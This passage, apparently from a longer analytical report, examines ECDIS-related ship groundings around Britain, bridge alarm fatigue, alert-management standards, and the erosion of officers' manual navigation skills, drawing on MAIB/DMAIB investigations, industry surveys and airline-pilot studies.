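The second officer of the *Muros*, by contrast, moved through the menus easily and knew that she could check one leg at a time, but she rarely used the function because so many of the dangers it listed were trivial. Her case makes one of MAIB's conclusions about the *Kaami* less certain. MAIB took the master's failure to run the automatic check as a sign that he did not understand the system. He may well not have understood it, since he found the display too cluttered and did not feel confident enough to change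 it. But an officer can understand a function and still see no point in using it. The *Kaami*'s ECDIS also held no record that could show whether the master had run the check.

Inspectors and auditors had missed the problems on all three ships. Ten days before *Ovit* grounded, an oil-industry inspector described its passage plan as well prepared. Two audits of the *Muros* in 2016 found nothing wrong with its navigation procedures. An internal audit of the *Kaami* a month before its loss covered voyage planning and the use of ECDIS, but the auditor did not check the contour or the look-ahead function. He had no ECDIS training and had never sailed with it as the primary means of navigation.

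### The British and Danish study

By 2017 MAIB had investigated enough of these accidents to doubt that a bad crew was the simple explanation for each one. It joined DMAIB in the study that took investigators aboard 31 ships. According to MAIB, the aim was to learn whether the findings of accident investigations represented the wider industry and, if so, why. MAIB's *Application and usability of ECDIS safety study* (2021) describes a qualitative method, based mainly on semi-structured interviews with the 155 users and on observations at sea between February and July 2018.

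The users thought ECDIS contributed to safety mainly by reducing their workload and improving their awareness of the ship's situation, and they credited real-time positioning with both. They rarely experienced serious malfunctions. DMAIB printed these favourable opinions alongside its table of 15 groundings from 2008 to 2017. The table includes all five ships described here except the *Kaami*, which grounded later.

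In four of the 15 cases, somebody had planned a route over a charted danger. In seven, the audible alarm was switched off or did not work, and in an eighth, the tanker *Freyja*, it was either not set or did not activate. The table lists poor knowledge of the system in four cases. It omits the fact that *CFL Performer*'s officers were untrained, which could have counted as a fifth. No entry uses the word "overreliance".

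The table is consistent with what users say. Continuous positioning worked on *Ovit*, *Muros* and *Kaami*, and the ships ran aground because of failures in planning, settings and lookout. Continuous positioning may also have prevented other groundings, which accident reports don't cover, by letting an officer see at a glance that the ship was drifting off its track.

The study also found that crews on ships that had not run aground had habits described in the accident reports, such as disabling alarms and using settings they poorly understood. This suggests that the crews in the reports were not unusually careless. It also makes it harder to show that these habits caused the accidents, since many ships with the same habits arrive safely.

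### Is overreliance the right word?

The Nautical Institute wrote that the officer of the watch on *CFL Performer* "placed undue reliance" on ECDIS. Some of the masters, managers and deep-sea pilots in the joint study said ECDIS users in general rely on it too much, usually meaning that officers look at the screen instead of out of the window. The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, tells officers in its bridge guide to avoid overreliance.

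DMAIB answered that users rely on ECDIS because it is usually right. The investigators on board also saw officers in open water pay little attention to the display, since hardly anything on it changed. They argued that admonishing users for overreliance is unlikely to work if the cause lies in the system's design. This is sensible, because people would have to ignore their own experience to distrust a machine that has been right for years.

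But much of the argument depends on that "if". The interviews show which features officers dislike, but they cannot show that a different design would have prevented a grounding. The explanation also implies that if reliability leads officers to rely on ECDIS, a more reliable ECDIS will lead them to rely on it more. The study itself suggests that the system should verify the ship's position automatically. That might have prevented the *Royal Majesty*'s grounding, but it would have made no difference to *Ovit*, whose displayed position was correct.

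MAIB's emphasis has shifted twice. In his foreword to the *Ovit* report, the chief inspector, Steve Clinch, criticised systems that officers could operate with key safety features disabled, while in the analysis MAIB accused the master of "an astounding level of complacency". By 2017, MAIB was saying that its earlier reports had concentrated on the operator's ability to use the system, and that continued misuse pointed to wider problems with the design. In the *Kaami* report, MAIB wrote that the joint study and others like it had not yet led to proper change, and that until they did, shipping companies would themselves have to ensure that their crews were competent.

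"Overreliance" is at best a partial description of these accidents. The officers trusted the displayed position, and it was right. Some of them trusted the planned route too much, but on *Ovit* and *Kaami* a colleague had drawn it, and officers could make the same mistake with a route pencilled on a paper chart. The officer on the *CSL Thames* was not looking at the ECDIS at all. The crews also relied on the automation too little, in the sense that the automatic functions that might have caught the errors were off, unread or misunderstood.

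The case for better design is strongest where a small change would have removed a specific source of error. A manufacturer could prevent users from entering the combination of depth settings used on the *Muros*, as some manufacturers already had, or move the words "no alarms" to another page. But changing the menus would not have made the *Ovit*'s chief officer look for the buoys.

### What accident reports leave out

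*Ovit* had passed safely through the Dover Strait three times in the three months before the grounding. MAIB believed that its officers had used the ECDIS without a working audible alarm for a considerable time, so the alarm may also have been silent on some of those voyages. We know of them only because the ship later ran aground.

Safe voyages matter because a fault that is common among accidents may be just as common everywhere else. DMAIB's table records a silent alarm in eight of its 15 groundings, counting the *Freyja*, so the odds are 8 to 7. Suppose that the alarm is also silent on one safe voyage in five, which gives odds of 1 to 4. The odds ratio is then

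(8/7) ÷ (1/4) ≈ 4.6

and a silent alarm goes with a much higher risk. If the alarm is silent on half of all safe voyages, the ratio is about 1.1, which suggests hardly any added risk. Both figures for safe voyages are invented, and interviews on 31 ships cannot supply the real one. The second is not absurd, since MAIB said that most operators in the study disabled alarms or ignored alerts.

The same difficulty affects any comparison between manufacturers. Two models, the Maris 900 and the Sperry VisionMaster, each appear three times in DMAIB's table. Without knowing how many ships carried them, nobody can tell whether they were worse than the others or just more common.

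Accident reports can still establish how a failure happened. Simulator tests for the *Muros* report showed that a particular pair of settings silences an alarm, which would be true even if only one ship had ever used them. The reports are weaker evidence about officers' skill. Investigators watched how the *Muros*'s second officer handled the menus and how *Ovit*'s officers read one page, but they did not report asking anyone to fix a position on a chart. Poor performance on that test would not have explained groundings in which the position was right.

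Hindsight also biases the findings. In October 2021 the tanker *Chem Alya* left a buoyed channel off the south coast of England and grounded on the Shingles Bank. MAIB's *Grounding of chemical tanker Chem Alya* notes that the bridge team did not make full use of the ship's ECDIS. The same is probably true of most bridge teams on most days, given that the officers in the joint study used so few ECDIS functions.

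The five main cases are also a narrow sample, because all of them happened in British waters and one organisation investigated them all. Inspections can find problems before an accident happens. The Australian Maritime Safety Authority's *Maritime Safety Awareness Bulletin* describes ships detained over safety-management failings linked to officers' unfamiliarity with ECDIS, which suggests the problem extends well beyond Britain. But inspectors tend to pick ships they already have reason to worry about, so detentions do not show how common the problem is either.

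Ships with paper charts run aground in similar ways. In February 2013 the cargo ship *Douwent* grounded on Haisborough Sand, the same shoal as *CFL Performer* and *Muros*, with a paper chart on the bridge. According to MAIB's *Grounding of general cargo vessel Douwent on Haisborough Sand off Norfolk, England*, the destination in the GPS receiver did not follow the planned sequence of waypoints, and the crew did not plot the position often enough. The officer was alone and had probably fallen asleep. On the Varne Bank in 2006, the third officer of the *Lowlands Maine* took a fix that correctly showed the ship back on its track, but he did not change the heading, and the ship crossed the track and grounded on the bank.

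To find out whether ECDIS has made groundings more or less common, researchers would need to compare the number of groundings per voyage with and without it. A comparison based on the dates when ECDIS became compulsory would wrongly count all five groundings as accidents without ECDIS, because the international timetable did not require any of the ships to carry it at the time. *CFL Performer* and *CSL Thames* ran aground before the rule took effect, *Ovit* had until at least 2015 to comply, and *Muros* and *Kaami* were too small for the rule to apply.

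## Why do bridge alarms stop working as warnings?

No audible alarm warned the officers in any of the five main groundings around Britain. Crews on ships that arrive safely also disable alarms, which is understandable because bridge alarms often sound when nothing is wrong.

### A contour in the wrong place

Suppose a ship has a draught of 10.5 metres and its officers want 1.5 metres of water under the keel. They enter 12 metres as the safety contour. The chart has contours at 10 and 20 metres but none in between, so ECDIS uses the 20-metre line. It then marks everything shallower as unsafe, including the water between 12 and 20 metres deep, which this ship can use.

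If the seabed shelves evenly from 20 metres to 10 over a distance of two miles, the water becomes too shallow for the ship some way past the line:

(20 − 12) ÷ (20 − 10) × 2 miles = 1.6 miles

A ship at 12 knots covers that distance in eight minutes. If the channel is 15 metres deep throughout, the water is never too shallow for the ship, but the alarm still sounds as it approaches the 20-metre line on the way in. After that, the contour alarm is of little use because the ship has already crossed the only line that triggers it. The screen doesn't help distinguish the channel from a bank ahead with only 8 metres of water, since it marks both as unsafe.

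Entering 10 metres instead would be worse, because the ship would run aground before it reached the line. The officers can allow for the tide, as Admiralty's guide to these settings does (2026). With 2.5 metres of tide, the ship needs only 9.5 metres of charted depth and ECDIS can use the 10-metre line, but somebody has to change the setting back before the tide falls.

Electronic charts usually have contours at 2, 5, 10, 20, 30 and 50 metres, a pattern often inherited from paper charts. Choosing the next deeper contour is safer, though Admiralty accepts that it can produce extra alarms in coastal waters. The setting is confusing enough that its guide mistakenly states that a contour set too deep makes the alarm sound too late. In fact, the alarm sounds too early when the contour is too deep and too late when it is too shallow.

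Other alarms concern the ship's route rather than water depth. Lloyd's Register is a classification society, which sets technical standards for ships and inspects them. In *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry*, its researcher Schliemann-Haug (2024) printed a letter from the captain of one of the world's ten largest cruise ships. The ship had to keep a marked corridor around its planned route all the way to the pier. The corridor had to be narrow to avoid covering charted dangers, and the ship's predicted path kept touching the edge. During arrivals, an alarm sounded every 10 or 15 seconds on 12 displays, slightly out of step. It exceeded 85 decibels on a bridge where the noise level was otherwise 55 to 60, and the helmsman could not always hear the orders. The captain wrote that on earlier equipment, putting electrical tape over the loudspeaker had been about the only way to reduce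 the noise.

Connecting bridge systems to one another adds more alarms. Schliemann-Haug cites a 2008 count by Baldauf and others that found 44 possible alarms in a stand-alone ECDIS and 173 in a complete integrated navigation system. The IMO then required 48 for the whole bridge. Designers propose alarms for their own equipment without considering the rest of the ship, and removing one may raise questions of liability.

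### What one alarm is worth

The following calculation uses invented figures. Divide a large number of coastal watches into ten-minute periods, and suppose that in one period out of 50,000 the ship is heading for shallow water without the officer knowing. The alarm always sounds in that period, but it also sounds in a fifth of the safe ones:

Real warnings: 1

Needless alarms: 49,999 × 0.2 ≈ 10,000

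Chance that a given alarm is real: 1 ÷ 10,001 ≈ 0.01%

This comes to about five alarms in a four-hour watch. An officer who stands two watches a day for 200 days a year would hear 10,000 needless alarms and one real warning in about five years. If each alarm takes half a minute to investigate, the officer would spend 83 hours checking alarms to find one real danger.

From the officer's point of view, silencing the alarm without looking is a reasonable habit, since it does no harm 10,000 times out of 10,001. The shipowner might prefer that the officer check every alarm, because the 83 hours this takes cost far less than a grounding. But the officer is supposed to spend those hours looking out of the window, which also prevents accidents.

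The habit of dismissing alarms fails when officers most need a warning, which is when they are distracted, dozing or confident in a bad plan and don't know about the shallow water ahead. An officer who believes the route is safe has good reason to dismiss the real warning as another needless alarm. The *Ovit* had harmlessly crossed into supposedly unsafe water more than an hour before it reached the Varne Bank.

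Reducing the number of alarms also helps less than one might expect. Halving the needless alarms raises the chance that any given alarm is real to only 1 in 5,000. For one alarm in ten to be real, the officer could hear only nine needless ones in the five years.

Most bridge alarms are less dramatic than a grounding warning, and some are useful on a safe voyage, such as a reminder of an upcoming turn. In *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry*, a conference paper with the same title as the 2024 report, Schliemann-Haug, Hemmingsen and Kloch (2025) asked officers about the ten most typical alarms they could recall. Bridge officers said that about a quarter of these required action, and that they read about a third and quickly forgot them. These are shares of the kinds of alarm that officers remember, so the proportion of alarms that need action each time one sounds could be quite different.

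Laboratory evidence supports this. Schliemann-Haug describes 1995 experiments in which participants had to decide how to respond to alarms. As false alarms became more likely, participants waited longer before looking for a fault and put less effort into the search.

### How officers cope with the noise

Investigators in the joint British and Danish study observed at sea that ECDIS alerts tend to become more frequent in confined waters, when a pilot is on board, the ship is in a buoyed channel and everyone is already watching where it is going. DMAIB reports that the alerts then distract the officers and add to their mental workload. Some officers never set the values that trigger alerts, such as the safety depth or the look-ahead zone. Others muted the sound, and some physically disabled the sounder where the menus did not allow muting. Many acknowledged each alert without investigating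 it.

These are sensible ways to get through a pilotage, but officers kept using them in coastal and open water, where an audible alarm would be most useful because a lone officer might not look at the screen for some time. DMAIB found this "difficult to understand", since fewer alarms disturb officers in those waters.

The study's other observations suggest an explanation. Some officers were reluctant to change ECDIS settings at all because they feared they could not restore them, and some companies prescribed settings that did not suit every stage of a voyage. An alarm sounder disconnected for the harbour also stays disconnected in open water unless somebody remembers to reconnect it after the pilot leaves, and nothing on a quiet night watch reminds them to.

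The two chief investigators blamed the equipment first. In a joint statement in the Department for Transport's *MAIB and DMAIB Report* (2021), they said the warning functions were hard to use and too coarse for pilotage waters, and that the resulting false alarms had reduced confidence in those functions. However, the study did not count the false alarms.

DMAIB also quotes a survey in which 45% of respondents agreed that crews silence alarms without investigating them. The survey is the Shipowners' Club's *Investigating the effects of bridge alarms*. The Club, a ship insurer, ran it in 2017 and 2018 with psychologists at Royal Holloway, University of London, and released the results in July 2019, according to the Royal Institute of Navigation's *Investigating the Effects of Bridge Alarms* (2019). Among masters, 44% agreed, as did 41% of chief officers, 48% of second officers and 60% of third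 officers.

The figure for third officers is based on few people. Most of the replies came from masters, and there were about 230 respondents in all, a total implied by the Shipowners' Club's report that 56 respondents, or 24%, seldom or never switched on the watch alarm. The Club circulated the questionnaire through trade publications and its own channels, so people fed up with alarms may have been more likely to answer. Respondents' agreement that crews silence alarms also doesn't show how often crews do it.

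Other answers help explain the practice. False alarms were a problem for 89% of respondents, and 57% disagreed that an alarm's sound indicates its urgency. Most (77%) agreed that crews sometimes ignore or silence recurring alarms when busy with other duties. But 85% said they knew the alarms and the systems behind them, so at least by their own account, ignorance was not the main reason.

On many systems, acknowledging an alarm resets it, so it sounds again the next time the same limit is crossed. Schliemann-Haug and colleagues found that engineers often muted alarms without acknowledging them, which kept the alarms from sounding again. According to the 2024 report, officers on some bridges did the same. This stops a faulty sensor from setting off an alarm every few seconds, but the alarm also stays silent if a real fault occurs later.

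### How many alarms are there?

Surveys and interviews record what officers think about alarms, but not how many there are. On a bridge, someone has to count them by hand because many of the systems share no common log. Schliemann-Haug reports three such counts on two sister cruise ships less than three years old. Engine-room alarms are easier to count because the central system usually logs them. The table lists bridge and engine-room counts separately and adds the figures from the captain's letter.

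| Place and ship | Period | Alarms | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge, first sister ship, Minorca to Mallorca | 15 h 49 min | 352 | 22 |
| Bridge, second sister ship, La Palma to Tenerife | 15 h 42 min | 105 | 7 |
| Bridge, first sister ship, Strait of Gibraltar at night | 2 h 41 min | 163 | 61 |
| Bridge, captain's ship, navigation alarms only | 14 days | 2,748 (196 a day) | 8 |
| Engine room, first sister ship, Minorca to Mallorca | 15 h 49 min | 728 | 46 |
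| Engine room, captain's ship | 7 days | 15,024 (about 2,150 a day) | 89 |

The officers described their passage through the Strait of Gibraltar as quiet. When observers asked how many alarms there had been, they guessed between 50 and 70, less than half the true number. They had been navigating mainly by looking out of the windows, while one of the lookouts went around muting the alarms. Schliemann-Haug takes this as a sign of alarm fatigue, the habit of silencing or ignoring alarms because most of them need no action. The observers were pleased that the officers had relied on looking outside, and that was probably the right choice that night, but it also meant that the alarms were no longer warning them of anything.

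The counts confirm that alarms are most frequent where the officers are busiest. They also allow a comparison with an investigation in 2004, which covered three passenger ships. All the figures are average alarms per hour on the bridge:

| Waters | First sister ship | Second sister ship | Three ships in 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open sea | 14.7 | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| Coastal | 26.1 | 10.5 | 10.8 |
| Confined | 41.6 | 14.2 | 26.2 |

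Schliemann-Haug averages the alarm rates of the two sister ships and concludes that alarms have become more frequent since 2004, by 197% in the open sea and 70% near the coast. But nearly all of the increase comes from the first ship. The second had about as many alarms near the coast as the ships of 2004 and far fewer in confined waters. Two voyages cannot establish a trend. The difference between the two ships is more interesting because they had the same equipment.

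The first ship used the settings its company prescribed, while the second used more relaxed ones its captain had ordered. The first voyage also began in a port with a long entrance, which would set off more radar and ECDIS alarms, and the second had slightly less traffic. So we can't attribute the whole threefold difference to the settings. Nobody recorded whether the relaxed settings would have missed a danger.

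Far more data comes from engine rooms. Lloyd's Register's *Effective alarm management in the maritime industry* (2026) analyses more than 40 million logged events from 11 ships, covering over 2,000 days of operation. The 2025 conference paper gives 2,000 hours, which must be a slip because one ship alone supplied a year of data. An event is any entry in the log, so the number of alarms is smaller.

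Cruise ships had the most alarms. The Maritime Executive's *LR incessant shipboard alarms can be solved with clear safety benefits* (2026) reports that the noisiest ship averaged about 2,600 alarms a day, and that fewer than half of the 11 ships stayed below 30 an hour, a benchmark from industry on land. Engineers, like bridge officers, underestimated the number of alarms. On one large cruise ship they estimated 22 an hour when the log showed 105, according to Lloyd's Register's *How the maritime industry can address alarm fatigue*. By contrast, observers in the engine room of a chemical tanker heard three alarms in eight hours, on a visit that included a departure, a short voyage and an arrival.

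Alarm rates in the engine room are a poor guide to conditions on the bridge. Schliemann-Haug noticed that irrelevant alarms seemed to bother bridge officers more than engine-room crew, even though the officers heard fewer, because officers have to keep steering and watching traffic while they deal with alarms, whereas machinery mostly regulates itself. The bridge counts also don't represent shipping in general, because they come from large, highly integrated cruise ships. Lloyd's Register did not visit any container ships, bulk carriers or general cargo ships, and three of the five ships in the British groundings were small cargo ships of that kind.

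### One alert for each problem

The main international remedy is Bridge Alert Management, a standard the IMO adopted in 2010. *Development of a Concept for Bridge Alert Management* (Motz, Höckel, Baldauf and colleagues, 2009) described bridges full of redundant alarms, with no central place where officers could see and acknowledge them. The standard sorts alerts into four ranks: emergency alarms for immediate danger to life or the ship, alarms for conditions that need immediate action, warnings for conditions that could become dangerous if nobody acts, and cautions, which appear on the screen without a sound.

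Where feasible, one situation should also produce only one alert. For example, if a power failure disables several devices, the officer should be alerted to the lost function rather than to each device that lost power. Since August 2021, the European Union has required relevant equipment newly installed on its members' ships to pass tests under a matching standard.

Both sister ships complied with Bridge Alert Management, so their alarm counts are the closest thing to a test of the standard. Schliemann-Haug concludes that it does not appear to achieve its goals. The counts don't fully support that conclusion, because nobody knows how many alarms the same bridges would have sounded without the standard. But they do show that a compliant ship can still sound more than one alarm a minute at busy times. The first ship's rate peaked at 74 an hour off Gibraltar.

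The test standard helps explain why, because it limits neither needless alerts nor the total number per officer. Each piece of equipment can pass on its own even if the bridge as a whole produces an unbearable number of alerts. European rules for large aircraft are stricter, requiring designers to minimise false and nuisance alerts and to check alerts in combination as well as individually.

Ranking alerts also works only if officers can tell the ranks apart. None of the officers Lloyd's Register interviewed distinguished between alarms and warnings, even after hearing the official terms. Schliemann-Haug writes that they call something an alarm if it sounds annoying and "blinks like an angry fruit salad". In tests of ECDIS knowledge by the ship insurer NorthStandard, half of the crew members struggled to distinguish high-priority alarms from general alerts, according to a July guide by Admiralty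 (2026).

### Removing alarms at the source

The International Hydrographic Organization, which sets standards for charts, tried to reduce alarms more directly by revising the rules for displaying electronic charts. Ships adopted the new version in 2017. The safety contour still triggers an audible alarm, but many rocks, wrecks and obstructions now produce only a mark on the screen. Admiralty says this makes the bridge quieter and the remaining alarms more meaningful. DMAIB says only that the revision has reduced the number of alarms "to some degree", and neither gives a count. The drawback is that an officer who isn't looking at the screen won't see the marks.

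The best evidence that alarms can be reduced comes from an engine room. One of the Lloyd's Register researchers spent seven days on a cruise ship working with its engineers on the ten most frequent alarms. They dealt with six, and the owner later dealt with the other four. Those ten had gone off about 223,500 times in six months, making up nearly half of the ship's total. Schliemann-Haug and colleagues calculated the reduction from past logs, so it is an estimate of what the repairs would have prevented, not a measured fall.

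Many of the repairs had little to do with alarm settings. For example, two valves in the steam plant were mounted incorrectly, so the controllers worked in reverse and the low-temperature alarms were correct. Muting the alarms or lowering their limit would have hidden the fault. Repairs can eliminate fewer of the alarms on a bridge, because many are caused by the shape of the coast and the width of a channel, which the crew can't change.

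### More depth lines on the chart

Better charts could solve the problem for the ship that needs 12 metres of water. Some new electronic charts already have contours every metre or half metre. S-102, a product in the new S-100 family of standards for navigational data, supplies depths on a fine grid. ECDIS could use this data to draw its own line at 12 metres and eventually adjust it for the tide. Water between 12 and 20 metres deep would then no longer appear unsafe, and the alarm would sound near the 12-metre limit.

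Mellor (2026), in *How the Industry is Building S-100 Readiness*, does not expect approved S-100 systems to go on sale until around 2028. From January 2029 all newly installed ECDIS must be compatible, but ships can keep older equipment. Crews have tried the new data in a simulator owned by the cruise company Carnival, making repeated port approaches and departures with layers for depth, tide and current. Admiralty, which publishes charts and has an interest in the new ones, says that finer depth data could reduce contour alarms but does not say by how much. Sailing the same approach with old and new charts and counting the alarms would test this.

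Even a good result would leave other problems. DMAIB expects depth data to remain poor in some parts of the world for many years. The captain's most frequent alarm came from the route corridor, and better depth data would affect that alarm only if it also let the crew draw a wider corridor.

### Is the officer awake?

The Bridge Navigational Watch Alarm System monitors the officer instead of the sea. It sounds if the officer does not press a button, or in some versions move about, within a set number of minutes. If nobody responds, it sounds an alarm elsewhere on the ship to summon help.

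The watch alarm does not need to distinguish safe water from dangerous water, so the safety contour cannot set it off needlessly. An alert officer may still find it irritating, and crews can leave it off, as about a quarter of respondents to the Shipowners' Club survey usually did. MAIB (2023) warned shipowners in a flyer that crews often bypassed both the alarm and the rule requiring a lookout at night. Accident reports cannot show how often the alarm works, because they leave out ships whose officers woke in time.

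The watch alarm also detects only an officer's failure to press its button. It might have helped on the *Douwent*, whose officer had probably fallen asleep, but the chief officer of the *Ovit* was awake and would have pressed the button.

### Can training cure alarm fatigue?

Training can prevent alarms caused by bad settings. According to Admiralty (2026), NorthStandard has tested ECDIS knowledge more than 5,000 times since early 2024 and found that officers often misunderstood alarms or configured them wrongly. In its August guide, Admiralty adds that over two-thirds of bridge teams did not know how to set the safety contour correctly, and that many systems then default to 30 metres. An officer who replaces that with a suitable value will hear fewer pointless alarms.

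But an officer who fully understands the system and enters 12 metres still gets the 20-metre line. Teaching officers to investigate every alarm would not work either. At the peak rate off Gibraltar, they would have had 49 seconds for each one and no time to look out of the window. Experience may even lead officers to stop paying attention to some alerts sooner. "Crossing area" alerts, for example, sound when a ship enters a charted zone. When Schliemann-Haug asked a highly experienced chief mate what they contributed to navigation, the mate replied, "Honestly… it brings none," and added that everybody on board had become numb to them.

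The people who most need training may be managers ashore. On the noisier of the two sister ships, the officers were using the settings the company required. Schliemann-Haug suspects that managers tend not to check whether the settings they prescribe are usable at sea, which leaves the captain to choose between following company policy and having a quieter bridge.

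## Are manual navigation skills being lost, and how would anyone know?

If officers no longer treat alarms as warnings, the ship depends on their ability to notice when the display is wrong and navigate without it. DMAIB's conclusion that officers' paper-chart skills are eroding is plausible, but it comes from interviews and observation, not from tests repeated over several years.

The investigators expected paper-chart skills to diminish because newly appointed officers will not have used paper charts at sea, and because ECDIS requires different skills. As these newcomers replace retiring officers, a company can lose the skill even if nobody forgets it. Suppose that 80% of its officers can navigate on paper. Each year a tenth of the workforce retires, all of them people with the skill, and newcomers without it take their places. After four years, only 40% can navigate on paper. Refresher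 courses for the older officers would not prevent this decline.

According to the same study, most maritime colleges were still teaching navigation with paper charts, so new officers had probably learnt to plot in a classroom, though not well, and then hardly ever done it at sea.

### What officers know about ECDIS

The investigators had much better evidence on how well officers understand ECDIS itself. Once officers were confident with everyday functions, they seemed to stop learning in any organised way, which may be why so many struggled to explain settings and sensor errors. One chief officer compared ECDIS to a phone with 50 apps, most of which the owner never uses. When officers got stuck, few opened the manual. They asked a colleague, usually the one who planned the voyages.

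On highly integrated bridges, most users had only a superficial idea of which sensors ECDIS needed and which just added information to the screen. They thought of it as a device that shows where the ship is, rather than as a display fed by several instruments with different weaknesses. This causes no trouble on an ordinary day, but when the position looks wrong, an officer who thinks this way does not know which instrument to suspect.

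Few users distinguished between a malfunction and an inaccuracy. The difference matters when the radar overlay does not match the chart. If a sensor has failed, the officer needs another way to find the ship's position. If the chart is wrong, the satellite position may still be accurate, but the officer needs to stay well away from anything shown on the chart.

Some ships held drills for ECDIS failures, but crews tended to just talk through them at a table because masters were reluctant to disconnect equipment such as the GPS. After real breakdowns, most users relied on technicians ashore and could not tell the investigators in detail what had gone wrong or how the technicians had fixed it. DMAIB also noticed that users were sceptical of functions they did not understand, such as alerts, but had unfounded confidence in the information on the screen.

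The study could not establish how much the standard ECDIS course, typically 40 hours long, was to blame, because many users could not remember when or where they had taken it or what it covered. The users with expert knowledge mostly worked for cruise lines with their own training or for tanker companies whose customers demand thorough familiarisation. This suggests training helps, although such companies may also attract better officers.

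### Two attempts to measure it

The insurer NorthStandard has since collected much more data. Its *FAQs ETA* describes an online assessment of 48 multiple-choice questions in 16 topics, from chart updates to alarm management. *ETA Report Offers First Ever Industry Benchmark of ECDIS Knowledge* (April 2026) gives findings from more than 5,000 assessments across almost 120 companies that NorthStandard insures. Besides the confusion over alarms and safety contours, two-thirds of bridge teams could not identify updates to electronic charts, and nearly half did not prioritize the correct chart scale when planning.

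Safety4Sea's *ECDIS knowledge gaps exposed* (2026), a trade summary of the report, adds that some respondents believed GPS to be "100%" accurate, and that many bridge teams relied too heavily on the automatic route check and did not examine the route closely enough themselves. The joint study found nearly the opposite, with some planners ignoring the automatic check and checking routes only by eye. Both may be true of different officers, but multiple-choice answers are weaker evidence of what officers do on a bridge than an investigator's observations there.

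Officers take the assessment anonymously, have four hours, and can take breaks between sections. NorthStandard stresses that it is "not a testing tool". Anonymity probably makes people more honest, but an officer at home can also look up the answers. If some did, officers know less than the results suggest. Others may have clicked through carelessly because nothing depended on the score. The 5,000 assessments may also come from fewer than 5,000 officers, since anyone can take it again.

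The assessment provides very little evidence about manual navigation skills. Only one of its 16 topics covers position fixing, which would be three questions if NorthStandard spread them evenly. Knowing that three bearings are better than two also doesn't show that an officer can take them well.

The published results don't show forgetting either. John Southam of NorthStandard told Admiralty that ECDIS knowledge can diminish over time, especially of features that officers seldom use. But people who retook the assessment scored higher. NorthStandard's announcement puts the gain at up to 10%, while Ship Management International's *Evidence supports safety impact of NorthStandard ECDIS Training Assessment tool* reports 10% as the average. By then, people from almost 200 companies had taken more than 7,000 assessments. According to NorthStandard's *ECDIS Training Assessment (ETA)*, officers immediately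 see an explanation of their right and wrong answers, so a second score partly measures how well they remember the first attempt.

In *From Paper to Digital*, Hasanspahić, Brčić and colleagues (2025) asked seafarers for their own opinions. They distributed an online questionnaire through maritime agencies, LinkedIn and respondents' contacts from December 2021 to December 2022. They analysed the answers of 154 active seafarers, most of them senior officers with at least ten years at sea. The median respondent strongly agreed that they knew enough to use ECDIS "proficiently and flawlessly", and also that more training would be useful.

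Different people took NorthStandard's assessment, so both sets of results could be accurate. But the contrast is a reason to distrust officers' ratings of their own competence. Among the survey's respondents, 38% agreed that modern navigation has reduced awareness and made officers rely too much on electronic aids, 31% disagreed and the rest were neutral. The question combined two claims, so some neutral respondents may have accepted one and rejected the other.

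About 82% of the respondents had used both paper and electronic charts. Only 16%, or about 25 people, had used ECDIS alone, which is too few to show much about a generation that has never worked on paper. Respondents named system crashes as the most frequent problem with ECDIS, whereas users in the joint study rarely experienced serious malfunctions. The ranking does not show how often crashes happen, but it suggests that some officers have needed a backup.

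### Which skills fade fastest?

Without direct measurements of navigators, the best evidence comes from general research on forgetting and from airline pilots. The usual starting point is *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, a 1998 review by Arthur and others. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) summarizes the review as finding that, without use, cognitive skills and skills that depend on accuracy decay faster than physical ones.

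A larger review, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), combined 1,344 results from 457 reports on skills that involve movement. People who didn't use a skill lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months, and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months. If plotting follows this pattern, an officer out of practice would lose accuracy faster than speed. The officer could spot a mistake in plotting three bearings because the lines would form a large triangle, but would have no such sign of a dead reckoning mistake until the next fix.

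These averages don't show when any particular skill will be lost. If a skill half lost after 6.5 months kept declining at the same rate, it would be gone by 13 months, but few people who have plotted thousands of fixes can have forgotten how to do it after a year. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a smaller analysis of 111 effects from 35 manuscripts, found a moderate overall loss of 0.38 standard deviations, but no clear linear relationship between the loss and the time without use.

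The closest comparison with a ship's bridge comes from a study in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working airline pilots who averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours. The pilots flew with different amounts of automation, while a second pilot carried out their orders but offered no advice.

The pilots' manual flying skills held up fairly well. Only 2 of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows the pilot how to move the controls) switched off. Even so, while approaching the airport area without either aid, they left the assigned course only once in 48 opportunities. They missed the assigned altitude 5 times in 48, compared with once with the autopilot, but the difference was not statistically significant. They had more trouble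 holding their speed during the busy climb after an abandoned landing.

The pilots then had to navigate by radio beacons instead of the flight computer. All 16 said they had learnt this thoroughly, but none still practised it.

| Navigation task without the flight computer | Pilots who made an error |
|---|---|
| Tune the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
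| Identify the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Fly the published heading after abandoning the landing | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot completed the exercise without any of the errors the researchers counted. The pilots could still operate the old equipment, but they often failed to consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next, tasks the flight computer normally did for them.

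The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the warnings. When an altimeter began to lag, every pilot remarked that something was wrong, but only 11 checked it against the other altimeters, which were working. All five who did not check strayed from their altitude, and so did seven of the 11 who checked. Pilots who said they sometimes practised handling puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others.

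Every couple of minutes, the researchers asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Thoughts unrelated to the flight made up 20% of the answers when the flight computer was navigating and 5% when it was not. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep their skills if they actively follow what the automation does, and lose them if they don't. If so, officers who watch ECDIS closely might keep their skills too. But a correlation among 16 people can't establish this, and some pilots may be less attentive with or without automation.

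A more basic weakness is that the researchers tested each pilot only once and had no earlier scores. They infer that navigation skills had faded because the pilots recalled being trained well, but some may never have been very good at navigating. A 1971 study by Mengelkoch and others trained pilots to proficiency, tested them, and tested them again after four months without flying. Their hand skills lasted but their cognitive skills deteriorated, so the two studies support each other. However, ships' officers, unlike the pilots in the 1971 study, never stop navigating altogether.

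Hand skills can fade too. Gan and Gan cite a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, in which recent practice predicted the quality of a manual approach better than total experience did.

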